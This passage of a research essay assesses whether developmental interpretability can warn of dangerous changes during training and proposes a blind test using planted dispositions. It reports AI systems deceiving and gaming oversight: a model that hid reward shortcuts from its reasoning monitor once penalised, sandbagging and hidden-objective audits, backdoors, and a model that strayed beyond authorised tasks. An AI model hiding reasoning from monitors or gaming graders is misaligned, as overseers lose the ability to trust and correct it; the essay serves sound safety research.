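Overlapping transitions are a separate problem because they can hide a dangerous one. Suppose a model goes through 10,000 transitions of equal size at random times over 100,000 steps, and each lasts 1,000 steps. About 100 will be under way at any moment, and chance alone will typically move that number up or down by about 10. One dangerous transition adds only 1, which would be too small to detect in a measure of the whole model.

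The Pythia results are consistent with this, since the LLC rose smoothly in every model with more than 70 million parameters. But Urdshals and colleagues first measured the LLC at step 2,000, or about 4.2 billion tokens. Howe found that induction had already emerged by 2.1 billion tokens in the five Pythia models he tested. The smooth curves therefore don't show whether the LLC would have detected the emergence of induction, the best-known transition, in a large model.

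Finer measurements can separate some overlapping changes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues, who tracked the loss on a million individual tokens through five pre-training runs. The loss on some tokens suddenly rose or fell at consistent points across the runs. But a developer who tracked loss this finely would have many more changes to investigate.

### Extending the theory to reinforcement learning

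Much of the concern about deception involves reinforcement learning, where a model might learn that misleading its graders earns a higher reward. The original theory doesn't cover this stage because it assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In reinforcement learning, the model's own behaviour produces the data, so the distribution changes as the model learns.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to this setting. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the reward that a policy earns. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.) To evaluate one policy using attempts made by another, they weight each attempt by

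probability under the policy being evaluated / probability under the policy that made the attempt.

An attempt that is three times as likely under the new policy counts three times as much. With these changes, the free energy keeps its earlier form,

F = nG + λ log n,

where n is now the number of attempts and G is the average regret. The theory predicts that an idealised learner will start with simple policies that earn less and move to more complex ones that earn more.

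The team tested this with a network that moves a mouse around a grid of 11 by 11 open cells to find cheese. In 25 runs, they put the cheese in the top-left corner 40% of the time and in a random cell otherwise. They had picked these settings because they most often produced three distinct phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Average LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
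| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

Phase 2 is a simple case of a model learning the wrong goal. The mouse looks competent whenever the cheese is in the corner, but fails when the cheese is somewhere else. The theory offers a reason why such a goal might last. Suppose the corner policy's average regret is higher by 0.05. Its LLC is lower by about 203, so the idealised learner prefers it until

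n / log n = 203 / 0.05,

or about 43,000 attempts. If training stops before then, the learner keeps the wrong goal.

The LLC added little as an early warning in this experiment, though. It jumped at each phase change, but regret fell sharply at the same points, so the changes would also have been visible in the reward curve. The LLC also rose when the mouse stopped pursuing the wrong goal, so an alarm triggered by large rises would have gone off as the mouse became better aligned.

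Applying this to a language model would be much harder. The main proof requires that no attempt can do better than the best average result from the same starting point. This holds if every action has a predictable outcome and the network can represent the best policy, but an agent that uses websites or other changing tools may not meet the condition. The team could calculate the best possible reward exactly in the grid, but nobody knows it for many real tasks.

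The weights can also become extreme for long answers. If a new policy gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a 1% higher probability, that answer's weight is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. A few answers could then dominate the estimate. Generating new answers for every draw would avoid this but take more compute. Elliott and colleagues leave open how their idealised learner relates to the training algorithms that developers use.

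### Choosing when to watch

Even with a suitable theory, developers would have to decide which part of training to monitor. Reinforcement learning may mostly strengthen behaviour that a model can already produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) links the success of reinforcement learning to whether the original model is likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 47% chance of including a success for training to reward. The chance falls to 0.6% if the model solves the task once in 10,000 attempts.

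Studies of models' internals suggest the same thing. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) followed models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters as they learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. Training neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts, but it changed which features were dominant in the middle layers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied training on mathematics and found that it mainly made the model use certain formatting tokens more often, such as those that separate steps or mark the answer. Both studies used harmless tasks, and longer training on harder ones might create more new structure.

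If dangerous dispositions follow the same pattern, as the persona in the fine-tuning experiments did, the structure behind them would form in pre-training, while its use was still harmless, and post-training might only make the model use it more. Neither stage would then be ideal for a transition detector. A developer might therefore use developmental measurements to find such structures in pre-training, then track how active they are in post-training.

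Short training experiments could help time this monitoring. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to successive pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model, using either correct or random rewards. On arithmetic problems, neither kind of reward helped early checkpoints, only correct rewards helped later ones, and eventually even random rewards improved performance. The timing varied between tasks and models. A developer could use the same test to find when post-training becomes able to produce a dangerous ability, although each ability would require a separate training run at each checkpoint.

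Reinforcement learning can have its own stages. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes models first consolidating basic abilities and then developing reasoning. But it also cites work by Cai and colleagues in which one dominant part of the parameter change accounted for almost all the improvement in reasoning and changed linearly. Where that holds, extrapolating the trend might give an earlier warning than waiting for a jump.

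### Why small-model results might scale

Supporters of developmental interpretability can point out that its methods have already scaled considerably. Timaeus reported in February 2025 that the number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, and that a few hundred are often enough even for large models. Sampling takes more memory than training, but standard ways of spreading the work across processors keep this manageable. The group's rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

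Some of the structure also carries over between model sizes. Gordon and colleagues found that the groups of tokens they had identified in a model with 14 million parameters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion. When Wang and colleagues applied the training weights calculated for their 9-billion-parameter reward model to versions with 2 billion and 27 billion, those versions also became less biased. The weights worked only partly on a model from a different family. In experiments by Aoyama's team, model size did not significantly affect when induction heads formed.

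This is good evidence that researchers will be able to take the measurements on larger models, and that common patterns in data have similar effects at different model sizes. Progress on safety has been slower than Timaeus hoped. In early 2025, the group planned to reach models with tens of billions of parameters that year and aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues described their reward model as the first use of patterning beyond small models and synthetic tasks. Resolution, whose founders include the leaders of Timaeus, said at its launch that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at frontier scale.

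The patterns that carried over are ones that small models can learn. A model with 14 million parameters can learn where brackets go, but it can't carry out a long cyberattack or keep up a deception over weeks of work. Researchers can use small models to practise calibrating an alarm, but if a capability appears only in frontier models, they will have no earlier examples of it forming.

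## Deciding what to do when a warning comes

Under the 2023 proposal, developers could respond to a dangerous transition by stopping the structure from forming or by aborting the run. Developers also have several less disruptive options. The table starts with the least disruptive response and lists what a developer has to know about the change before each one makes sense.

| Response | When it happened | Where in the network | What it is |
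|---|---|---|---|
| Save more checkpoints and test harder | Roughly | Useful for studying the mechanism | A broad theme helps in choosing tests |
| Inspect recent data | To within a few batches | Not needed | A theme, if there is too much data to read |
| Change the data or the objective | Useful but not essential | Only if the change targets particular components | What formed, and which data strengthen it |
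| Return to an earlier checkpoint | When the change began | Not needed | Enough to know what to do differently |
| Pause | Recently enough for a pause to matter | Useful for the investigation | A specific worry to investigate |
| Abandon the run | Not needed | Not needed | Strong evidence that it is dangerous and that nothing milder will fix it |

An alarm based on the whole model's local learning coefficient (LLC) shows only when the change happened. That is enough to start extra testing, which can run while training continues, but seldom enough to guide an inspection of pre-training data. In a Pythia run, the 1,000 steps before an alarm contain about 2.1 billion tokens, and because developers usually shuffle the data, those tokens look much like any others. Inspection is more practical in post-training, where Anthropic's staff traced password guessing to faulty computer-use tasks.

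Lead time is less important when a developer can return to an earlier checkpoint. A developer who notices a change 10,000 steps late in a 143,000-step run can go back and repeat 7% of the training. The warning has to come before the behaviour mainly when the model could do harm during training, for example if it is working on real computer systems. But repeating the same steps on the same data would probably produce the same structure, so the developer also needs to know what to change.

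Pausing training doesn't change the model, so it is worthwhile only if further investigation could change the decision, and if continuing to train in the meantime would be risky or wasteful.

### A rule for choosing

A simple rule is to choose the response with the lowest expected total cost,

C + p(1 − e)H,

where C is the cost of the response, p is the chance that the alarm is right, e is the share of the harm that the response prevents, and H is the harm if the developer does nothing. A response is better than carrying on if peH is greater than C.

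Suppose a developer measures every consequence in days of delay. The day counts and prevention rates below are invented. The values of p come from the earlier example with 200 transitions, in which an alarm had an 8% chance of being right, or a 62% chance once a second test had confirmed it.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented | Total if p = 8%, H = 100 | Total if p = 62%, H = 100 | Total if p = 62%, H = 1,000 |
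|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0% | 8 | 62 | 620 |
| Change the data | 2 | 50% | 6 | 33 | 312 |
| Go back and change the data | 10 | 80% | 12 | 22 | 134 |
| Abandon the run and start again | 60 | 95% | 60 | 63 | 91 |

If the alarm is unconfirmed and the harm is moderate, the developer should change the training data. Once a second test confirms the alarm, going back to an earlier checkpoint is better. Abandoning the run becomes the best choice when the harm is ten times as great.

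The same numbers show how much the second test is worth. Without it, the best option has an expected total of 6 days. With it, the developer goes back if the test confirms the alarm and carries on if it doesn't, and the expected total falls to about 3.5 days. The test is therefore worth running if it delays training by less than about two and a half days. (This assumes that the two tests make independent errors.)

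The rule becomes impractical when the possible harm is very large. If H is 10,000 days, abandoning the run is the best response even to an unconfirmed alarm, with a total of 100 days compared with 170 for going back. But the detector in this example raises about 11 alarms per run, nearly all of them false, so the developer would almost never finish a run. For catastrophic harm, the developer would need a detector with far fewer false alarms, or a milder response that prevents nearly all the harm.

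### Correcting a misaligned model

The best evidence on how much harm a response prevents comes from research on emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on secure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, after 35 steps of four examples each, which is about 2% as much data as had caused it. The team give the total as 120 examples, although 35 × 4 is 140. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%.

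These scores make the repair look more complete than it was. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour decreased, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health data may therefore have suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing the original training. Wang and colleagues stress that they have shown an easy fix only for this type of misalignment. Because the misbehaviour was not hidden, they could also tell whether the fix had worked.

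Early stopping is one way of going back to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code for about 40 steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They looked for the last checkpoint at which a model was not significantly more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Of the seven combinations of model and seed that became misaligned, five had learned at least 90% of the task by that checkpoint, and the other two had learned 75% and 87%. This method needs no lead time, because a developer can detect misalignment at one checkpoint and use the one before.

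Early stopping works less well when the task is close to the misbehaviour. With reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared when models had made only 39% of their progress on average, and stopping early never avoided misalignment in a model that had learned 90% of the task. A checkpoint that passes the test may also be less safe than it looks. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code.

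OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers access to checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

They chose all their stopping points using behavioural tests, not an internal signal. They do mention work by Fierro and Roger, who compared changes in a model's weights with a known "misalignment direction" and could detect the problem during training without testing behaviour. The evidence for that method is limited to models with 7 billion parameters.

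### Defending a run from the start

A developer can also try to prevent misalignment throughout fine-tuning. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested five defences on small Qwen models in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). The percentages below are averages over four bad datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Defence | Fall in broad misalignment | Main drawback |
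|---|---|---|
| Penalise predictions that differ from the original model's | 92% | The model can't learn some unfamiliar tasks |
| Penalise activations that differ from the original model's | 2% | It barely works |
| Add an "evil" direction to the activations during training | 97% | It ruins reinforcement learning |
| Tell the model to be evil in the training prompts | 42% | It works much better in a larger model than in this one |
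| Mix in 5% of selected safe data | 94% | It needs extra data and some misaligned models to select them |

Adding an evil direction during training works because a model can fit bad data by becoming more malicious, and if the direction is already there, training shifts the weights less that way. The developer removes the direction afterwards. But when Kaczér's team used this method in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model's accuracy stayed at 66% with weak steering and fell to 38% with the strength they had used in fine-tuning. Ordinary training raised it from 66% to 91%.

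The penalty on predictions had a different drawback. Models trained with it scored 0–1% on algebra problems whose operators had swapped meanings, compared with 30–38% for models trained normally. The penalty did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, so it isn't clear how often it would hurt performance on real tasks.

The team selected the safe data by scoring each example on how much worse misaligned models predicted it than an aligned model did, then keeping the examples with the largest gaps. They also removed refusals, which made the model less coherent. This method still worked for insecure code when the misaligned models were trained only on medical, legal and security advice. Most of the fine-tuning results come from single runs.

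Mixing in 5% of safe data takes so little effort that a developer could do it in every fine-tuning run without waiting for a warning. An alarm would be more useful for deciding when to apply the penalty on predictions, because applying it in every run could prevent some models from learning their task. Both defences, though, require the developer to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to prevent.

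### Steering which structure forms

*Patterning* uses susceptibilities in reverse, to calculate which change in the data would produce a desired response in the network. If χ is the table of susceptibilities and dμ is the desired change in the measurements, the smallest suitable change in the data is

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a kind of inverse that also exists for tables that are not square. Suppose a measurement rises by 3 for each unit of extra repeated text and by 1 for each unit of extra code. The smallest change that raises it by 1 is then 0.3 units of repeated text and 0.1 units of code.

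The researchers first applied this to the induction circuit in their model with 3 million parameters. They used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, then multiplied those tokens' share of the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each setting. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Multiplying by 2 or 4 made them form sooner, and models trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. Suppressing the circuit had the side effect of changing how the model responded to word parts, numbers and opening brackets, and every multiplier other than 1 raised the loss on ordinary text.

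A second experiment is closer to the problem of dispositions. The researchers trained models to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, but left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which method it learned, because a model that counts gets them wrong.

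At equal loss, the theory's idealised learner prefers the solution with the lower LLC, so the researchers looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than the other. They then generated more of these examples and trained 100 models on each new dataset:

- Strings that would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets raised the LLC of the nesting solution and hardly affected the counting one. All 100 models learned to count, and their average accuracy on the excluded strings was 0.4%, compared with 31% for models trained on the original data.

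- Strings with almost equal numbers of brackets were meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution. They lowered both LLCs instead, but lowered that of the nesting solution more. Average accuracy still rose to 50%.

This is good evidence that small changes in data can determine which of two equally successful solutions a network learns. The second result supports the method less strongly, because the researchers got the outcome they wanted through a mechanism they had not intended. They suggest that their changes were too large for the theory, which describes infinitesimal changes. They could also tell which models counted and which checked the nesting by testing them on the excluded strings. A developer choosing between an honest model and one that only pretends to be honest would have no equally simple test.

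Patterning is also far from ready to be used in response to a warning. In both experiments, the researchers changed the data before training started. They hope to adjust the data during a run as structure forms, but have not done so. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. They expect this ratio to fall with larger models and with methods that predict susceptibilities instead of measuring them all. They write that the connection to safety needs further study.

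When a developer knows what structure to prevent, simpler methods may be enough. The same researchers stunted the spacing fin without calculating anything, by replacing long runs of spaces in the training data with single spaces.

### Training against the signal

A developer might instead train the model to keep the warning signal low, by adding the signal s to the loss as a penalty:

L + cs.

Training can lower s by weakening the dangerous disposition, or by changing the model so that s no longer detects it. Both changes reduce the penalty, and the formula does not favour the one the developer wants.

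Google has described an accidental example. It reads its models' written reasoning to check whether they are taking shortcuts to earn a reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning too. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

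*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably made the model in the first run stop mentioning them.

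Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left out of the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Internal signals could fail in the same way. If a developer penalised the output of a deception probe, training could rotate the model's representation of deception until the probe no longer detected it. *Patterning* suggests that developers could one day aim for a model in which no component responds to deception in the data. But if a developer chose training data to remove that response, its absence would no longer be independent evidence that the model was honest.

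A developer can cause a similar problem without adding a penalty, by retrying until the monitor raises no alarm. Suppose 90% of runs with a recipe produce a deceptive model, and the monitor misses one in ten of these but never raises a false alarm. Then 9% of all runs are deceptive and pass, and 10% are honest and pass. A developer who stops at the first run that passes ends up with a deceptive model 47% of the time, so changing the recipe would help more than retrying it.

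The usual precaution is to correct the model with one measurement and check it with another that was not used in training. Kaczér and colleagues did this when they steered models with an evil direction but judged the result by the models' answers. Removing whatever rewards the bad behaviour also helps, as Anthropic did with its faulty computer-use tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause.

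### What has made developers hold back

Two leading developers held back in late 2026, and neither is reported to have relied on a developmental signal. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reports that OpenAI decided not to go ahead with the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI therefore acted on evidence from the model's behaviour, and it was deciding whether to release the model, not whether to stop training.

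In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic decided on it before there was a run to monitor.

As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Researchers could use a wait like this to make slow measurements, such as the susceptibilities of many components, without adding further delay.

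## Designing a test that could settle the question

Nobody has yet asked a team to monitor a training run and warn of a danger they had not been told about. Howe's forecasts of induction passed blind tests, but Howe knew which ability to expect and which attention heads to watch. Other groups have tested whether investigators can find a hidden danger in a finished model, and their experience is useful for designing a test of early warning.

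### Blind audits of finished models

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another team tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model trained to seek high scores from reward models and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). People who have learned the answer can't play again, so Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents.

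AuditBench extends this approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent investigates a model without knowing its behaviour and then makes ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which generates varied pieces of text for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the model's internals helped less, and on the hardest group of models no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. Because every model has a hidden behaviour, the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

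In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, or sandbagged, and three harmless ones, some with odd habits such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and 50% or less for each harmless one. After 160 person-hours, they had judged one of the five correctly and were suspicious of all three harmless models. When they were also allowed to fine-tune the models, they judged two correctly. Taylor and colleagues note that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate detection rates.

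The largest precedent is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on models with hidden triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes 19,264 models, about half with a planted trigger. Research teams submitted detection software, and a government laboratory ran it on models the teams never saw. False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because ordinary models learn shortcuts from their data that behave much like planted triggers.

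These tests all examined what was in a model, but not when it had formed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) comes closer. Its detector's score crossed the alarm threshold within the first few dozen steps of training a backdoor, while the backdoor was still unstable. But by then the model was already producing the planted behaviour, often on prompts that should not have triggered it, so the alarm did not come before the first bad behaviour.

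### Training the models

A test of early warning needs builders to plant target structures in networks and two teams to try to detect them. The developmental team would use only the local learning coefficient (LLC), susceptibilities and similar measurements. The comparison team would use any other method a developer might try.

The builders could follow *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which studied memorisation by training pairs of language models that differed only in some inserted text. It also trained six more models, each with a billion parameters, that received the inserted text only during a chosen half or quarter of training. The insertions made up 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens and did not reduce general performance.

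To test early warning, the inserted text would teach a target ability or tendency that fits a broad definition of danger, such as "the model can hide information from people or tends to mislead them". Both teams would know the definition but not the targets. One target could be the ability to translate an invented cipher, and another could be a tendency to answer wrongly when a question suggests that nobody will check the answer. Ten targets with ten runs each would make 100 planted runs, and the insertions would start at a random step in each run.

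The 300 clean runs would be of three kinds:

- 100 would have ordinary training with nothing inserted.

- 100 would have scrambled versions of the planted text. For the cipher, the builders would pair each message with the wrong translation. For the tendency to mislead, they would keep the same number of wrong answers but spread them at random, so that they had nothing to do with checking. An alarm here would show that the signal responds to strange or bad data.

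- 100 would learn something new but harmless, such as converting between invented units. An alarm here would show that the signal can't separate dangerous changes from other changes.

The builders would have to test each model throughout training, because a planted target can disappear. Wei's team found that the final model had not retained text inserted only in the first quarter of training. Some planted runs may never learn their target, and these belong in neither group, because an alarm might have been right if training had continued.

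### What each team would see

The developmental team would submit software, as in TrojAI, because with direct access to the models they could just prompt them. The referee would run the software on each checkpoint and return only the measurements, in training order. After each set, the team would have to decide whether to raise an alarm before seeing the next. This rule excludes any method that needs the finished model or can recognise a plateau only after it ends.

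The comparison team would get the loss on many slices of data, the weight norms, the gain Fisher, behavioural tests, probes and fine-tuning. Each team could use 5% of the training compute. If an LLC estimate uses 26 million tokens, as it did for the largest Pythia model, 5% of a 100-billion-token run is enough for about 190 estimates. Measuring the whole model at 50 checkpoints would leave about 140, roughly enough to measure every component of a model like Pythia-1B once. The developmental team would have to decide when to measure individual components, as a developer would.

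One team should use both kinds of method, with the same total budget as the other teams, since a developer would rarely have to choose between the two.

Everyone would practise on 40 labelled runs with different targets, then attempt the scored runs only once. In TrojAI, teams could submit software roughly every 12 hours and gradually tune it to the hidden models, so the organisers held back another set of models to measure this tuning. Later rounds provided fewer labelled examples, in some cases only one clean model and one with a planted trojan, to encourage methods that generalise.

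### Rules to fix beforehand

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| When has a disposition appeared? | The model answers wrongly at least 5 percentage points more often when nobody will check, at two checkpoints in a row |
| What counts as an alarm? | One per run, which the team can't withdraw |
| What if it comes before the first planted text? | It counts as a false alarm |
| What if it comes late or never? | The lead time is zero |
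| How many false alarms are allowed? | At most 8 in the 300 clean runs |
| How is "where" scored? | Removing the five components the team names must weaken the behaviour more than removing the five the comparison team names |
| How is "what" scored? | A judge who doesn't know the answer matches the team's description to one of 20 targets, half of them harmless |

The builders know what they planted, so they can measure its onset much more precisely than either team can. With 4,000 questions of each kind, a 5-point difference is more than four times the sampling error. For the cipher, they could use the probability the model assigns to the correct translation. They should also publish the lead times for a lower threshold, to show whether any lead remains under a more sensitive test.

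Howe also gave late alarms a score of zero. If the main score is the median lead over all 100 planted runs, a team has to give early warning in more than half of them to score above zero. That is demanding, but a developer who misses most dangers gains little from a long warning of the rest.

Removing components is a safer way to score a claim about where the structure is than asking the builders, who may not know. TrojAI's evaluators knew the trigger word in one model but could not show that a sparse autoencoder had isolated a feature for it.

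### How many runs it takes

Howe's 33 blocked runs could at best bound the false-alarm rate at about 9%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs with no false alarms, and each false alarm would raise the bound.

| False alarms in 300 clean runs | Highest true rate compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 8 | 4.8% |

Requiring no false alarms would be too strict. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would still have a 78% chance of raising at least one in 300 runs. Allowing up to eight would still show that a passing detector's rate is below 5%, and a detector with a rate of 2% would pass about 85% of the time. The limit should apply to all the clean runs combined, but the results for each kind are also worth reporting. If 100 runs of one kind produced no false alarms, that would show the rate for that kind is at most 3%.

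If a team detected 80 of the 100 planted runs in time, its true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. A comparison of two teams depends on the runs that only one of them catches. If there were 28 such runs, a split of 20 to 8 or better for the developmental team would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, but 17 to 11 or better would happen about 17% of the time. These figures treat the runs as independent, which isn't entirely true, because a method that can detect one cipher will probably detect it in all ten runs that use it. The test therefore provides less evidence about new kinds of target than 100 independent runs would.

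Forking runs from shared checkpoints would save compute, but it could reduce the effective sample size. If the 300 clean runs were forks of only 10 original runs, and false alarms depended entirely on structure that formed before the fork, the effective sample size would be 10. Even a result with no false alarms would then be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 26%.

The whole experiment, including practice runs, would take about as much compute as training one 22-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens. That is far more than Howe's single graphics card could supply, but a large AI company or a government institute could easily provide it.

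### Whether planted dispositions are too easy to find

The most serious objection is that a planted disposition may differ from one that develops on its own. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data. It compared each model's activations on only the first few tokens of unrelated web text, before and after fine-tuning. The differences revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking had shifted towards words like "culinary" on text unrelated to food.

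An AI agent that saw these differences identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. An interpretability method could therefore do very well on planted models by detecting a side effect of the planting.

Minder's team tested several remedies:

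- Mixing in unrelated text worked best. One unrelated example for every ten planted ones already weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents mostly failed. In one of the three models, though, the mixing also made the planted facts much weaker.

- Using fewer planted examples weakened both the traces and the planted facts.

- Blocking the relevant concepts during fine-tuning had only a limited effect.

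However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, recommend against mixing in chat data arbitrarily, because it can damage the model's ability to hold a normal conversation. They prefer to train on pairs of better and worse answers, then average the new weights with the original ones. They also found that one simple interpretability tool worked less well on damaged models, so careless planting can make a test too hard as well as too easy.

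In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with seven methods, matching how strongly the models showed each planted behaviour. The behaviours still varied greatly by method in how readable they were. They were often harder to read when the team worked them into the model's original post-training data, and much harder when the team trained a fresh model on the answers of a model that already had the behaviour.

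These results favour planting the targets during pre-training. With planted text at 0.08% of the data, there would be about 1,250 ordinary tokens for every planted one, whereas Minder's experiments used at most two unrelated examples for each planted one. TrojAI's organisers also noticed that copies fine-tuned from one original are easy to compare with it, and training each model from scratch removes that shortcut. To check the remaining traces, the builders could run Minder's method on the practice models and drop any kind of target it identifies easily.

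In these runs, the model would still learn its dispositions from examples. A natural disposition might instead develop because training rewards it, as password guessing did in Anthropic's faulty tasks. The test's builders could add a smaller set of runs in which a flawed grader rewards misleading answers but nobody demonstrates them. They couldn't choose when the tendency appeared, but they could measure when it did. If a signal detected the demonstrated dispositions but missed these, relying on it in a real run would be unsafe.

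### Lodging forecasts during a real run

A frontier run can't supply 300 controls, but it can test forecasts of dangers that nobody planted. Before each round of evaluations, the developmental team would write down which scores will cross a stated level, in what range of training steps, and with what probability. It would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, so that any later change could be detected, and reveal the forecasts after the developer had run its usual evaluations. The comparison team would do the same using past scores, the loss and fine-tuned checkpoints.

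A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the developmental team gives a 70% chance that a hacking score will pass 50% in the next tenth of training and the comparison team gives 40%, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.36 if it happens, and 0.49 and 0.16 if it doesn't. One run could contain hundreds of forecasts, but a general improvement in the model would move many of its test scores together, so the forecasts would provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

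The developer would have to provide:

- checkpoints at regular intervals, with enough hardware to compute gradients on them;

- a log of changes to the learning rate, batch size and data;

- the evaluation results, but only after the forecasts are sealed;

- permission to publish the score, whatever it is.

The developer could keep the weights in-house by running the team's software on its own machines, as TrojAI's laboratory did. The developer shouldn't read the forecasts early, because acting on one could change the outcome. But an independent referee should read them immediately and pass on any warning of serious harm. Any forecast the referee passes on would not be scored.

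Without repeated runs or controls, this test can't measure a false-alarm rate. Howe thinks the most practical idea for developers to adopt from the induction experiments is a library of runs in which a capability can't form. A developer could build this library from smaller models trained with the same recipe and use it to set alarm thresholds before the large run begins.

### Results that should change minds

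A sceptic should take early warning seriously if the developmental team or the combined team has a positive median lead, stays within the false-alarm limit, and clearly beats the comparison team. The result should hold for tendencies as well as abilities, and the lead should remain positive under the more sensitive test of onset. Better forecasts on a real run would then resolve most of the remaining doubt about planted models.

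Proponents should give up the stronger claims if the comparison team does as well with the same budget, or if the developmental alarms usually come only when the behaviour appears or later. The test would be fair only if proponents approved the model size, sampler settings and budget beforehand, because otherwise they could reasonably blame a failure on any of these. The builders would also have to show that the planted targets had formed.

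The fine-tuning experiments suggest that the test is quite likely to show useful warning of new abilities but little or none of new tendencies. That result should persuade sceptics to support using developmental interpretability to monitor for capabilities, and proponents to stop presenting it as a defence against deception.
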